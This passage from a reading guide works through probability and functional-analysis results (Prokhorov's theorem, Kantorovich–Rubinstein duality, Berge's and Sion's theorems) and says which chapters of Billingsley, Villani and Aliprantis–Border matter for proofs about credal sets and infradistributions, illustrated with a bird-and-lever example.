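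3. For an open set G, let β(G) be the supremum of α(H) over the sets H in 𝓗 that lie inside G. The aim is to find a probability measure m with m(G) = β(G) for every open G.
4. Show that β of a union of open sets is at most the sum of their β values. For two sets G₁ and G₂, divide a compact H inside the union by comparing each point's distances to the complements of G₁ and G₂. One part of H then lies inside G₁ and the other inside G₂. For infinitely many sets, the compactness of H means that finitely many of them already cover it.
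5. For any set M, let β*(M) be the infimum of β(G) over the open sets G that contain M. By step 4, β* is an outer measure. Closed sets divide every other set additively under β*, so β* is a countably additive measure on the Borel sets.
6. The whole space has measure at least α(K_u) ≥ 1 − 1/u for every u, so its measure is 1.

If H lies inside G, then mₙ(G) ≥ mₙ(H), and mₙ(H) converges to α(H) along the subsequence. Taking the supremum over H gives lim inf mₙ(G) ≥ m(G), so the subsequence converges weakly to m by the portmanteau theorem. Step 6 uses tightness to keep the limit from losing mass.

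Billingsley treats only probability measures, while the pairs in an infradistribution contain measures of any total mass. Theorem 5.1 extends to these measures by a short argument. A tight sequence of measures with bounded total mass has a subsequence whose total masses converge to some number c. If c = 0, the subsequence converges to the zero measure. Otherwise, we can divide each measure by its total mass, use Theorem 5.1 to find a further subsequence that converges, and multiply its limit by c.

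### Finite observation sets

When A and O are finite, the whole space (A×O)^ω is compact, so it can serve as the set K in the definition of tightness for every ε. Every family of probability measures on it is therefore tight, and Prokhorov's theorem reduces to the compactness of Δ((A×O)^ω).

The proof is also shorter. There are countably many finite histories, so the method in step 2 gives a subsequence along which the probability of every finite history h converges to some number p(h). The empty history has p = 1. Each p(h) equals the sum of p over the one-step continuations of h, because there are finitely many of them and limits preserve finite sums. These numbers define a measure m by Carathéodory's extension theorem, and the subsequence converges weakly to m by the test for finite histories.

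A reader who works only with finite A and O can therefore skip steps 3 to 6. To treat Δ((A×O)^ω) as a compact metric space, the reader also needs a metric for weak convergence, such as the Prokhorov metric in Section 6 or the KR distance.

### Infinitely many observations

The short proof fails if O is infinite, because the limit of an infinite sum need not equal the sum of the limits. For example, let the outcome be a single observation N from the natural numbers 1, 2, 3, …, with distance 1 between any two different numbers, and let mₙ be the point mass at n.

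Suppose some subsequence converged weakly to a probability measure m. Each set {k} is both open and closed, so m({k}) would be the limit of mₙ({k}) along the subsequence, which is 0 because mₙ({k}) = 0 once n exceeds k. Summing over all k, the whole space would have measure 0 under m instead of 1, so no subsequence converges weakly. The sequence isn't tight either, because every compact set here is finite and so has probability 0 under mₙ for large n.

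Billingsley gives the same example on the real line and describes the mass as "escaping to infinity". In another example, half the mass stays at 0 and the other half spreads evenly over the interval from −n to n, so half the mass disappears without moving in any one direction. In Problem 5.3, the reader works out the general rule that a set of point masses is relatively compact exactly when the points have compact closure.

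The lost mass can leave an agent with no worst case. Suppose the loss is 1 − 1/N and the agent knows nothing about N. Every distribution over N has an expected loss below 1, but point masses on large N come arbitrarily close to 1. In the earlier example of a lever with an unknown delay, adding weak limits to the set supplied the missing worst environment. Here the set already contains every probability distribution on the natural numbers, so there is no weak limit to add.

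A worst case exists again if, for example, the agent knows that the mean of N is at most 10. By Markov's inequality, N then exceeds 1,000 with probability below 0.01, and similar bounds hold for every ε, so the set of possible distributions is tight. It is also closed, because by Billingsley's Theorem 3.4 the mean of a weak limit is at most the lim inf of the means. The set is therefore compact and has a worst distribution. Since the mean of 1/N is at least 1 divided by the mean of N, the expected loss is at most 0.9, and the point mass at 10 attains that value.

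The same method works for infinite histories with finitely many actions. If the mean observation is at most 10 at every step, let K be the set of histories whose observation at every step t is at most 10·2^(t+1)/ε. The observation at step t exceeds this bound with probability below ε/2^(t+1), so K has probability above 1 − ε. K is compact because it is a countable product of finite sets.

### Why the chapters on C and D can wait

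Chapters 2 and 3 of Billingsley (pages 80 to 179) cover random functions of continuous time. C is the space of continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1, which includes the paths of Brownian motion. D also allows functions with jumps, such as the path of a process that counts random arrivals. An agent that acts at steps 0, 1, 2, … produces a sequence, so its histories belong to neither space.

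Continuous time makes weak convergence harder to establish. In Example 2.5, the function zₙ rises from 0 to 1 by time 1/n, returns to 0 by time 2/n, and stays there. For any fixed, finite list of times, zₙ is 0 at all of them once n is large. But the distance between two functions in C is their largest difference, so zₙ is always at distance 1 from the zero function. The point masses at zₙ therefore do not converge weakly to the point mass at zero, even though their distributions at every finite list of times converge to those of the point mass at zero. For this reason, much of Chapter 2 develops ways to prove tightness in C.

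The discrete counterpart of zₙ is a lever that releases seeds only at step n. Its history is at distance γⁿ from the history without seeds, so the point masses on these histories converge weakly to the point mass on the seedless one. This happens because a difference that disappears from every finite beginning can only move to later steps, which count less in the distance between histories. Someone studying agents that act in continuous time would need C or D. Chapters 4 and 5 are also optional, since they cover dependent random variables and other kinds of convergence, which the agent proofs do not use.

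### The book as a first text

Published opinions support the book as an introduction to weak convergence for people who already know measure theory. In his preface, Billingsley recommends studying it before the "industrial-strength treatises". The publisher's page quotes a review from *The Statistician* (2000) that calls the book a classic and expects supervisors to urge it on their research students. The reviewer says it would have taken a reader to the forefront of research thirty years earlier but now provides an initial grounding. The praise is weak evidence because publishers choose favourable quotations, but the remark about the book's level agrees with Billingsley's own.

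Not all course teachers begin with *Convergence of Probability Measures*. In his reading list *Probability Theory* (1998, updated February 2026), Cosma Shalizi recommends Billingsley's *Probability and Measure* and names Olav Kallenberg's *Foundations of Modern Probability* as his preferred text for teaching stochastic processes. He lists *Convergence of Probability Measures* among the technical books he has yet to read, so its placement isn't a judgment of its quality. Billingsley's shorter *Weak Convergence of Measures* (1971), hosted on the University of California, Davis, mathematics site, reaches weak convergence on its second page.

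The proof of Theorem 1.1, on pages 7 and 8, is a good test of whether to start with the 1999 book. It shows that, for any ε > 0, every Borel set lies between a closed set and an open set whose difference has probability below ε. It first checks this for closed sets, then shows that the sets with this property are closed under complements and countable unions. A reader who cannot see why these two steps are enough should start with *Probability and Measure*.

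## What does Villani add, and which chapters suffice?

Billingsley's tests show whether a sequence of distributions converges, but an agent theorist often needs to know how far apart two distributions are. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) distance measures this and also bounds the difference between their expected losses. Total discounted loss has Lipschitz constant 1 on histories, so if two distributions are at KR distance 0.01, their expected total losses differ by at most 0.01.

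Villani's *Optimal Transport: Old and New* adds a second description of this distance, as the least movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into another. A reader needs parts of four of the book's thirty chapters. If A and O are finite, a page of elementary argument can replace them.

### Couplings and the transport cost

A coupling of two distributions m and m′ is a pair of random variables (X, Y) on one probability space such that X has distribution m and Y has distribution m′. X and Y can depend on each other in any way that preserves these distributions. Suppose one lever releases seeds with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.6, and let X and Y be 1 if the first and second lever, respectively, release seeds and 0 otherwise. If X and Y are independent, they differ with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. We could instead draw one uniform random number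 u between 0 and 1, and let the first lever release seeds if u < 0.4 and the second if u < 0.6. Then X and Y differ only when u is between 0.4 and 0.6, which has probability 0.2.

The transport cost between m and m′ is the smallest expected distance E d(X, Y) over all couplings. If "seeds" and "no seeds" are at distance 1, the transport cost between the two levers is 0.2. No coupling gives a smaller expected distance, because the second lever's probability of releasing seeds is 0.2 higher than the first's.

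*Optimal Transport* (Villani, 2009) allows any cost c(x, y) for moving a unit of mass from x to y, but the agent papers need only c = d. A lowest-cost coupling of m and m′ exists on every Polish space. The couplings form a tight family, so by Prokhorov's theorem some sequence of them with costs approaching the infimum converges weakly. Its limit is a coupling that costs no more than the infimum.

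### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

Let m(f) be the expectation of f under m. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that the transport cost equals the KR distance:

min over couplings of E d(X, Y) = sup over f with Lipschitz constant 1 of m(f) − m′(f).

It holds on every Polish space, provided that the transport cost is finite.

One inequality takes a line. For any coupling and any f with Lipschitz constant 1,

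m(f) − m′(f) = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ E d(X, Y).

Every coupling gives an upper bound on the KR distance, and every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound. Many proofs about agents need only an upper bound, so they can use couplings without the rest of the duality theorem.

Villani explains the other inequality with bakeries and cafés. Let m describe where bakeries produce bread, m′ where cafés consume it, and d(x, y) the cost of carrying a loaf from x to y. A transport company offers to buy bread at x for a price p(x) and sell it at y for p(y). Bakeries and cafés accept only if p(y) − p(x) ≤ d(x, y), since otherwise they would carry the bread themselves. The company's profit is m′(p) − m(p), which can't exceed the transport cost. The hard part is to find prices that make the two equal.

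The proof builds these prices from a best coupling:

1. Let S be the support of the coupling, the smallest closed set of pairs (x, y) that has probability 1. For any pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) in S, sending bread from x₁ to y₂, from x₂ to y₃, and so on, with x_N supplying y₁, can't be cheaper in total. If it were, rerouting a little mass in this way would lower the cost of the best coupling. Villani calls this property cyclical monotonicity.
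2. Fix a pair (x₀, y₀) in S. For each chain of pairs (x₀, y₀), …, (x_k, y_k) in S, consider the function of z given by [d(x₀, y₀) − d(x₁, y₀)] + … + [d(x_k, y_k) − d(z, y_k)]. Let p(z) be the supremum over all chains.
3. Cyclical monotonicity gives p(x₀) = 0. Each chain defines a function with Lipschitz constant 1, so p also has Lipschitz constant 1 and is finite everywhere.
4. If (x, y) is in S, adding it to the end of a chain shows that p(z) ≥ p(x) + d(x, y) − d(z, y) for every z. Taking z = y gives p(y) − p(x) ≥ d(x, y), and the Lipschitz condition turns this into an equality.

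The optimal coupling is concentrated on S, so taking expectations gives m′(p) − m(p) = E d(X, Y). Therefore f = −p attains the supremum.

A September 2006 draft of Villani's *Optimal transport, old and new* is available online. It reaches cyclical monotonicity differently, by approximating m and m′ with random samples and solving the finite problems. Villani notes that his proof avoids the Hahn–Banach theorem, which the proofs about infradistributions use for their own duality. The draft's informal version of his proof has one inequality reversed. The expected cost of a coupling is at least the company's profit, but the draft has "at most".

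### Two environments that agree for 100 steps

Suppose two environments have the same observation probabilities at steps 0 to 99. At step 100, the first certainly releases seeds and the second certainly doesn't. The bird follows the same policy in both, and γ = 0.9.

We can couple the two distributions over histories by using the same random draws in both environments for the first 100 steps. The two histories then first differ at step 100, so their distance is always 0.9^100, about 0.000027, and the KR distance is at most 0.9^100. The KR distance equals this bound because the function that is 0.9^100 on histories with seeds at step 100, and 0 on all others, has Lipschitz constant 1 and attains the bound.

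The total variation distance is 1, since the event "seeds at step 100" has probability 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Villani defines total variation as twice the smallest probability that X and Y differ, so the distance is 2 in his convention.

The same coupling shows that if two policies agree for the first T steps, the distributions over histories they produce in any one environment are at KR distance at most γ^T. The credal-set proofs use this bound to show that a crisp causal law is continuous, but derive it by splitting the space of histories into cylinders and comparing integrals on each.

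Couplings also help when the environments differ slightly at every step. The two levers from earlier release seeds with probabilities 0.9 and 0.901. If the bird always presses and both levers use the same random number at each step, their histories first differ at step t with probability 0.001 × 0.999^t. The expected distance is the sum of 0.001 × 0.999^t × 0.9^t over all t, which is 0.0099, although the total variation distance is 1.

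### An exact formula for histories

On the space of histories, we can calculate the KR distance and prove duality at the same time. Let V_k be the total variation distance between the distributions of the first k action–observation pairs under m and m′. Then

KR(m, m′) = (1−γ)(V₁ + γV₂ + γ²V₃ + …).

To show that the KR distance is at least this large, let s_k(h) be 1 if m gives the first k pairs of h a higher probability than m′ does, and −1 otherwise. Define

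f(h) = ½(1−γ)(s₁(h) + γs₂(h) + γ²s₃(h) + …).

If two histories first differ at step t, their first t terms agree, so their values of f differ by at most (1−γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t. So f has Lipschitz constant 1. The expectations of s_k under m and m′ differ by 2V_k, so m(f) − m′(f) equals the right-hand side of the formula.

For the other direction, we choose a large depth N and match as much probability as possible between identical beginnings of length N. We then match as much of the remainder as possible between histories that share their first N−1 pairs, then those that share N−2, and so on. For each k up to N, after the step for length k, the probability left over for each beginning of length k comes from only one of the two distributions, so the two histories differ in their first k pairs with probability exactly V_k. The distance between two histories is (1−γ) times the sum of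 γ^(k−1) over all k such that they differ in their first k pairs. The expected distance therefore exceeds the right-hand side of the formula by at most γ^N, which goes to 0 as N grows.

The easy inequality connects the two halves, and the formula gives both the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance and the transport cost. The proof uses neither Prokhorov's theorem nor cyclical monotonicity.

For the levers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.901, the formula gives a KR distance of about 0.004, so the step-by-step coupling overestimated it by a factor of about 2.6. The expected total losses differ by 0.001.

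The formula also shows that, as γ approaches 1, the KR distance approaches the total variation distance between m and m′ on infinite histories. The numbers V_k never decrease as k grows, and they approach this total variation distance. Their discounted average gives more weight to large k as γ grows, so it approaches the same limit.

### Test functions between −1 and 1

Agent papers often define the KR distance using only functions f with values between −1 and 1, as the credal-set proofs do. On histories, this restriction doesn't change the distance. Two histories are at most 1 apart, so a function with Lipschitz constant 1 varies by at most 1, and subtracting its value at a fixed history gives a function with values between −1 and 1. Because m and m′ both have total mass 1, subtracting a constant changes m(f) and m′(f) equally and leaves their difference unchanged.

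Restricting the test functions to values between −1 and 1 matters on spaces with diameter greater than 2. On the real line, for example, point masses at 0 and 5 have KR distance 5, but the restricted functions can separate them by at most 2. The restriction also matters for measures with different total masses, such as those in infradistributions, because adding a constant to a test function then changes the difference between its integrals.

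### Theorem 6.9

Theorem 6.9 relates the KR distance to weak convergence. It covers a family of distances W_p, called Wasserstein distances, which use the p-th power of d as the cost and then take the p-th root. The KR distance is W₁. Let X be a Polish space with metric d, let x₀ be any point of X, and consider probability measures under which the mean distance to x₀ is finite. For p = 1, the theorem is that the KR distance between mₙ and m tends to 0 if and only if

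- mₙ converges weakly to m, and
- the mean distance to x₀ under mₙ converges to the mean distance to x₀ under m.

The second condition is needed on an unbounded space. On the real line, let mₙ put probability 1 − 1/n on 0 and 1/n on the number n. These measures converge weakly to the point mass at 0, but their mean distance to 0 is always 1, and so is their KR distance to the limit.

If X is compact, the distance to x₀ is a bounded continuous function, so weak convergence implies the second condition and is therefore equivalent to KR convergence. A bounded metric is enough for this equivalence, and Villani notes that replacing any metric d with the bounded metric d/(1+d) preserves the topology. When X is compact, Δ(X) is also a compact metric space under the KR distance. This theorem is numbered 6.7 in the 2006 online draft.

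On a compact space, KR convergence is equivalent to weak convergence, and both directions have short proofs. The credal-set proofs already show that KR convergence implies weak convergence. Billingsley's proof of the portmanteau theorem gives the same result, because the functions it uses, max(0, 1 − d(x, F)/ε), have Lipschitz constant 1/ε.

Conversely, suppose mₙ converges weakly to m. The functions with Lipschitz constant 1 and value 0 at x₀ form a compact set in the metric of largest difference, by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. So for any ε > 0, we can choose finitely many of these functions such that every function in the set is within ε of at least one of them. The expectations of the chosen functions converge, so the KR distance is eventually below 3ε.

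The compact-space argument in the credal-set proofs covers only the first direction. It shows that expected loss is continuous in the KR distance. Proving that credal sets are compact in that distance requires Prokhorov's theorem and the second direction.

### Which chapters, and which book

The page numbers below come from the 2009 edition.

| Chapters | Pages | Contents | Use for agent proofs |
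|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–20 | Couplings; change of variables | Pages 5–6 and 10–12 |
| 2–3 | 21–38 | Applications of couplings; history | Skip |
| 4 | 43–50 | Existence of best couplings | Read the existence theorem |
| 5 | 51–92 | Cyclical monotonicity; Kantorovich duality | Read up to duality for bounded continuous costs |
| 6 | 93–112 | Wasserstein distances; Theorem 6.9 | Read with p = 1 |
| 7–30 | 113–902 | Transport along paths; smoothness; curvature | Leave |

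In the draft, the first 11 of Chapter 5's 27 pages cover duality for bounded continuous costs, and the rest extend it to discontinuous and unbounded costs. Setting p = 1 simplifies Chapter 6 because several inequalities about p-th powers reduce to the triangle inequality.

Chapters 7 to 30 rely mostly on paths. Chapter 7 moves mass gradually along continuous curves, and the later chapters connect this motion with the curvature of the space. In the space of histories, every continuous path stays at one history. This is because every cylinder is both open and closed, so a continuous path that starts inside a cylinder can never leave it. An agent theorist working with histories can therefore stop at page 112.

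Villani's shorter book, *Topics in Optimal Transportation* (2003), is the better choice for a reader who wants an introduction to optimal transport. Villani labels it "Introduction" and his longer book "Reference text" in his lecture slides, *Optimal Transport in Geometry* (2008). According to the publisher's description, the shorter book assumes only basic measure theory and functional analysis, and readers who intend to study infradistributions need functional analysis anyway.

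The relevant chapters of Villani's shorter book are 1, on duality, and 7, on the metric side of transport. The publisher's web page lists them as 2 and 8 because it counts the introduction as a chapter. The draft of the longer book gives four equivalent descriptions of convergence in W_p but refers to Theorem 7.12 of the shorter book for the proof. The shorter book also has a chapter of problems, and its 2016 reprint includes corrections.

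More recent texts cover the same material. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) covers Wasserstein distances and Kantorovich duality in its first chapter. *Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory* (Chapon, 2025) is a set of lecture notes of about 21 pages, but its section on duality treats the squared distance, so a reader who needs the KR distance would have to adapt it.

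### Should a newcomer open Villani at all?

Someone who works only with finite A and O can skip Villani at first. Duality follows from the formula for histories, which also makes the special case of Theorem 6.9 almost immediate. The KR distance tends to 0 exactly when every V_k tends to 0, which happens exactly when the probability of every finite history converges. By the earlier test for histories, this is equivalent to weak convergence.

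For other compact spaces, the two short proofs above replace Theorem 6.9. The credal-set proofs define the KR distance by test functions, so they don't need the hard half of duality. Bounding distances with couplings requires only the easy half. Chapter 5 is useful when a proof needs the exact distance or the form of an optimal coupling.

Chapter 6 is worth reading in full for Polish spaces that are not compact, because the argument with finitely many test functions fails there. To prove that weak convergence and converging mean distances imply KR convergence, Villani takes a best coupling of mₙ and m for each n. Prokhorov's theorem and a result from Chapter 5 on the stability of best couplings show that these couplings converge weakly to the one with Y = X. For the converse, he first proves that any Cauchy sequence in W_p is tight. He also shows that the measures with finite mean distance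 to x₀ form a Polish space under the KR distance. A theorist can start from these theorems when extending results about credal sets to an infinite observation set.

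## What does Aliprantis and Border cover that the probability books leave out?

Billingsley and Villani study distributions one at a time or in sequences. Proofs about credal sets also need distances between sets, a theory of functions whose values are sets, and a way to recover a credal set from its worst-case expectations. Aliprantis and Border's *Infinite Dimensional Analysis* (third edition, 2006) covers all three in about 80 of its 704 pages.

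### Distributions as functionals

A functional maps functions to numbers. On a compact metric space X, each Borel probability measure m defines a functional on C(X), the space of continuous real-valued functions on X, by sending each f to its expectation m(f). This functional is linear, is non-negative when f is non-negative, and sends the constant function 1 to 1. Conversely, by the Riesz representation theorem (Chapter 14), every functional on C(X) with these properties is the expectation under exactly one Borel probability measure.

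The proof is short for histories. Let L be a functional with these properties. The indicator function of a cylinder, which is 1 on the cylinder and 0 elsewhere, is continuous, so L assigns it a value. Because L is linear, when a cylinder splits into smaller cylinders, their values sum to the value of the original. Carathéodory's theorem then extends these values to a measure m. L and m agree on every function that depends only on the first n pairs of a history. For any ε > 0, every continuous function is within ε of such a function for some n, so L and m agree on all of C(X).

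From this point of view, mₙ converges weakly to m if the functionals converge at each f. Functional analysts call the topology of this convergence weak*, the name used in Chapter 15. Alaoglu's theorem states that the linear functionals L on C(X) with |L(f)| ≤ max |f| for every f form a compact set in the weak* topology. To prove it, we can treat L as a list of numbers, one for each f, with the entry for f between −max |f| and max |f|. The space of all such lists is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Limits preserve the equations that define linearity, so the linear functionals form a closed subset. Limits also preserve non-negativity and the value at the constant 1, so the Riesz theorem gives a second proof that Δ(X) is compact.

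Alaoglu's theorem also holds for the bounded continuous functions on the whole numbers, but the Riesz theorem fails there. The point masses at 1, 2, 3, … accumulate at functionals that give each number mass 0 but give the constant function 1 the value 1. These functionals correspond to charges, which are additive over finitely many disjoint sets but not always over countably many. The Banach–Mazur limits in Section 16.10 also correspond to charges that are not countably additive.

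Charges, which are finitely additive but need not be countably additive, explain the gap in *LBIT Proofs 1*. If h(f) is the lower limit of f(N) as N grows, then no pair of a measure and a number lies above h, but every Banach–Mazur limit does, and these limits are given by charges. Anyone who checks proofs on Polish spaces should read Section 14.2, which covers the linear functionals on bounded continuous functions.

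### Recovering a credal set from its worst cases

For a credal set C, let W(f) be the largest expectation m(f) over m in C, which is the worst case if f is a loss. The function W determines C, because C contains exactly the distributions m with m(f) ≤ W(f) for every continuous f. Every member of C satisfies these inequalities by definition. For a distribution m₀ outside C, we have to find a function f with m₀(f) > W(f):

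1. Since C is closed, some neighbourhood of m₀ contains no member of C. In the weak* topology, this means that there are finitely many continuous functions f₁, …, f_k and an ε > 0 such that every m in C differs from m₀ by at least ε in the expectation of at least one of them.
2. Map each distribution m to the point T(m) = (m(f₁), …, m(f_k)) in k-dimensional space. The image T(C) is compact and convex, and it does not contain T(m₀).
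3. Let p be the point of T(C) nearest to T(m₀), and let a be the vector from p to T(m₀). Because T(C) is convex, none of its points lies further than p in the direction of a.
4. The function f = a₁f₁ + … + a_kf_k therefore has a higher expectation under m₀ than under any member of C.

Sections 5.9 to 5.13 prove separation theorems for much more general spaces, starting from the Hahn–Banach theorem. For credal sets, finite-dimensional geometry is enough.

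The worst-case probabilities of events do not determine a credal set. Suppose a lever releases red seeds, black seeds or nothing, and the bird knows only that red seeds are at least as likely as black ones. The only bound this puts on the probability of an event is that black seeds have probability at most 0.5. A distribution with probability 0.2 for red, 0.5 for black and 0.3 for nothing meets that bound, but it makes black seeds more likely than red. A loss of 1 for black seeds, −1 for red seeds and 0 for nothing excludes this distribution, because its expected loss is 0.3 and the worst-case expected loss over the credal set is 0.

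A countable list of losses is enough, because C(X) has a countable dense subset. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) characterises which lists of numbers can be a credal set's worst-case expected values for these losses. The numbers must be consistent, so no credal set can have 0.2 as its highest probability of seeds and 0.7 as its highest probability of no seeds, because the two probabilities sum to 1 under every distribution.

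### From credal sets to infradistributions

Theorems 4 and 5 of Kosoy and Appel's foundational theory extend this result to infradistributions. By Theorem 4, the function h of an infradistribution H is concave, monotone and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Theorem 5 is the converse and recovers H from h using the convex conjugate. The theory sets h(f) = −∞ if f takes values outside [0, 1], so only functions with values in that range affect the conjugate.

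We can prove that this rebuilding works by separation. Let (m₀, b₀) be a pair outside H. The nearest-point argument gives a continuous function g and a number c such that m₀(g) + cb₀ is less than the infimum of m(g) + cb over H. (The image of H in k-dimensional space may not be closed, so we use the nearest point of its closure.)

Adding any positive multiple of an admissible pair to an element of H gives another element of H. So m(g) + cb cannot be negative for any admissible pair (m, b), or the infimum would be −∞. Let δₓ be the point mass at x. The admissible pair (0, 1) gives c ≥ 0, (δₓ, 0) gives g(x) ≥ 0, and (−δₓ, 1) gives g(x) ≤ c.

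If c were 0, g would be 0 everywhere and could not separate anything. So c is positive, and f = g/c has values between 0 and 1 and satisfies m₀(f) + b₀ < h(f). Therefore H contains exactly the pairs with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. We still need the Hahn–Banach theorem to recover h from H.

A space with a single outcome shows why Theorem 4 requires uniform continuity rather than a Lipschitz bound. On this space, f is a number x between 0 and 1, and a measure is a mass m. The function h(x) = √x has all the required properties. For m ≥ 1/2, the largest value of √x − mx is 1/(4m), so H contains the pairs (m, 1/(4m)) for arbitrarily large m. These pairs are minimal, so the minimal pairs have unbounded mass, and √x has infinite slope at 0. Functions with a Lipschitz bound can converge uniformly to √x, so requiring a Lipschitz bound would exclude some limits of infradistributions.

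### Distances between credal sets

The Hausdorff distance between two compact sets is the smallest δ such that every point of either set is within δ of some point of the other. If the probability of seeds is between 0.3 and 0.9 in one credal set and between 0.4 and 0.7 in another, the distance is 0.2, because 0.9 is 0.2 away from 0.7, the nearest point of the smaller interval.

If credal sets C and D have a small Hausdorff distance under the KR distance between distributions, their worst cases are similar. Suppose every m in C has a partner m′ in D at KR distance at most δ. Then m(f) ≤ m′(f) + δ for every f with Lipschitz constant 1, so the worst case of f over C is at most δ above its worst case over D. The converse also holds for credal sets, so the Hausdorff distance is the largest difference between worst cases over all such f. In the example, a loss of 1 for seeds has worst cases 0.9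 and 0.7, and a loss of 1 for no seeds has worst cases 0.7 and 0.6. Section 7.11 relates the Hausdorff distance to worst cases on normed spaces.

Caprio and colleagues prove that the credal sets on a compact metric space form a compact space under a Hausdorff distance. Every sequence of credal sets therefore has a subsequence that converges to a credal set.

### Berge's maximum theorem

If an agent's credal set depends on its policy θ, the map φ from θ to the credal set φ(θ) is a correspondence. Two kinds of continuity matter for correspondences with non-empty compact values:

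- φ is upper hemicontinuous if, whenever θₙ converges to θ and mₙ belongs to φ(θₙ), a subsequence of mₙ converges to a member of φ(θ).
- φ is lower hemicontinuous if, whenever θₙ converges to θ, every member of φ(θ) is the limit of some sequence of members mₙ of φ(θₙ).

Together, they are equivalent to continuity in the Hausdorff distance.

Claude Berge's maximum theorem of 1959 states that if φ is upper and lower hemicontinuous with non-empty compact values, and the loss f(θ, m) is continuous, then the worst-case loss over the distributions m in φ(θ) is continuous in θ. The set of worst distributions is also non-empty and compact for each θ, and upper hemicontinuous in θ.

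For the proof, let v(θ) be the worst-case loss and let θₙ converge to θ. Upper hemicontinuity gives a subsequence of the worst distributions for θₙ that converges to a member of φ(θ), so v cannot jump down at θ. Lower hemicontinuity lets us approximate a worst distribution for θ by members of φ(θₙ), so v cannot jump up at θ. Berge also proved the theorem by combining separate results, according to *Historical Note on Berge's Maximum Theorem* (2018).

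Suppose, for example, that the bird bets on lever 2, which releases seeds with a probability p between 0.3 and 0.9. It chooses a stake s between −1 and 1, loses s/2 if seeds appear and gains s/2 if they don't, so its expected loss is s(p − 0.5). The worst-case loss is 0.4s for positive s and 0.2|s| for negative s. This loss is continuous in s, but the worst p jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 as s increases past 0, and at s = 0 every p in the interval is equally bad. *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity* (2024) uses a geometric example, the set of points of a square that lie furthest in a given direction. This set is usually a single corner, but it is a whole side when the direction is perpendicular to that side.

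The theorem fails if φ is only upper hemicontinuous. Suppose a keeper promises that seeds will appear with probability at least 0.5 if the bird presses the lever with any positive probability θ, and promises nothing if θ = 0. The credal set for p, the probability of seeds, is the interval from 0.5 to 1 when θ > 0 and from 0 to 1 when θ = 0. This correspondence is upper hemicontinuous but not lower hemicontinuous, because p = 0 is possible at θ = 0 and no p below 0.5 is possible for any positive θ.

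Let the bird's expected loss be 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1θ, so that pressing adds a small loss. The worst-case loss is 0.45 + 0.1θ for θ > 0 and 0.9 for θ = 0. It falls as θ approaches 0 but jumps at 0, so the bird has no best policy. Crisp causal laws rule this out because the credal-set proofs show that they are continuous in the Hausdorff distance.

Half of the theorem is enough to prove that a best policy exists. If φ is lower hemicontinuous, the worst-case loss is lower semicontinuous, meaning that it can only jump down at a limit. It therefore attains its minimum on the compact space of policies.

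### Michael's selection theorem

Ernest Michael published his selection theorem in 1956. According to nLab's *selection theorem*, if F is a lower hemicontinuous correspondence ("semicontinuous" in nLab) from a paracompact space to a Banach space, with non-empty, closed, convex values, then there is a continuous function f with f(x) in F(x) for every x. Every metric space is paracompact, and a Banach space is a complete normed vector space.

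For example, let F(x) be the interval from 0 to 1 for each x between 0 and 1, except that F(1/2) contains only the number 1. F is lower hemicontinuous, and the function 1 − |x − 1/2| is a continuous selection.

The proof builds a selection by successive approximation. For a given ε, it starts with a point of F(x) at each x. By lower hemicontinuity, that point is still within ε of F(x′) for all x′ near x. A partition of unity (Section 2.19) blends the chosen points into a continuous function, and convexity keeps the blend within ε of F. The proof repeats this with ε halved each time, keeping each new function close to the previous one. The functions converge uniformly to a continuous function, whose value at each x lies in F(x) because F(x) is closed.

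In the betting example, the set of worst probabilities has closed, convex values but fails the assumption of lower hemicontinuity at s = 0. Any selection must jump from 0.3 to 0.9 there, so no continuous selection exists. A proof that needs one worst distribution for each policy therefore has to use a measurable selection, which Section 18.3 covers.

Convexity is also necessary. Let F(z) be the set of square roots of a complex number z on the unit circle. This correspondence is continuous, but if we follow one root as z goes once around the circle, we arrive at the other root, so again there is no continuous selection.

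### Sion's minimax theorem

The third edition's table of contents lists no minimax theorem. Maurice Sion's theorem, from 1958, concerns a function f(a, m) on two convex sets, at least one of them compact. It requires f to be lower semicontinuous and quasiconvex in a (the points a where f is at most any given number form a convex set), and upper semicontinuous and quasiconcave in m (the same with "at least"). Then

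inf over a of sup over m of f(a, m) = sup over m of inf over a of f(a, m).

For an agent whose credal set does not depend on its policy, this means the best worst-case loss equals the loss of a Bayesian agent that holds the least favourable distribution in the set. In the bet, the bird's best stake is 0, with a worst-case loss of 0. If the bird knew p, it would stake 1 or −1, depending on which side was better, and its expected loss would be −|p − 0.5|. This loss is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is also 0.

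The equality needs the credal set to be convex. If p could be only 0.3 or 0.9, the best stake would still be 0, but a bird that knew p would gain at least 0.2.

If the agent has finitely many options with losses f₁, …, f_k and can randomise, the separation argument proves the equality. Let v be the largest value, over m in C, of the smallest coordinate of T(m) = (m(f₁), …, m(f_k)). No point of T(C) has all its coordinates above v, so a hyperplane separates T(C) from the set of points whose coordinates all exceed v. Its normal vector has non-negative entries a₁, …, a_k, which we can scale to sum to 1. The agent that picks option i with probability aᵢ then has a worst-case loss of at most v. No mixture does better, because every mixture has an expected loss of at least v under a distribution in C that attains v.

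Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* and Hidetoshi Komiya's three-page *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (1988) cover the case of infinitely many options. Border's earlier book on fixed point theorems also has a chapter with a minimax theorem.

### Which sections to read, and what they rest on

The page numbers in the table come from the printed third edition. Those in the PDF are 13 to 20 higher, so section numbers are more reliable. The last column is based on what the mathematics requires, because a reader can often skip most of an earlier chapter.

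| Need | Sections | Pages | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff distance | 3.16–3.17 | 109–119 | Chapter 2; 3.1–3.7 |
| Separation of convex sets | 5.9–5.14 | 195–213 | Chapter 2; 5.1–5.8 |
| Weak* topology; Alaoglu's theorem | 6.5–6.6 | 235–241 | Chapter 5; 6.1–6.3 |
| Worst cases as functions of the loss | 7.10–7.11 | 288–294 | 3.16; Chapters 5 and 6 |
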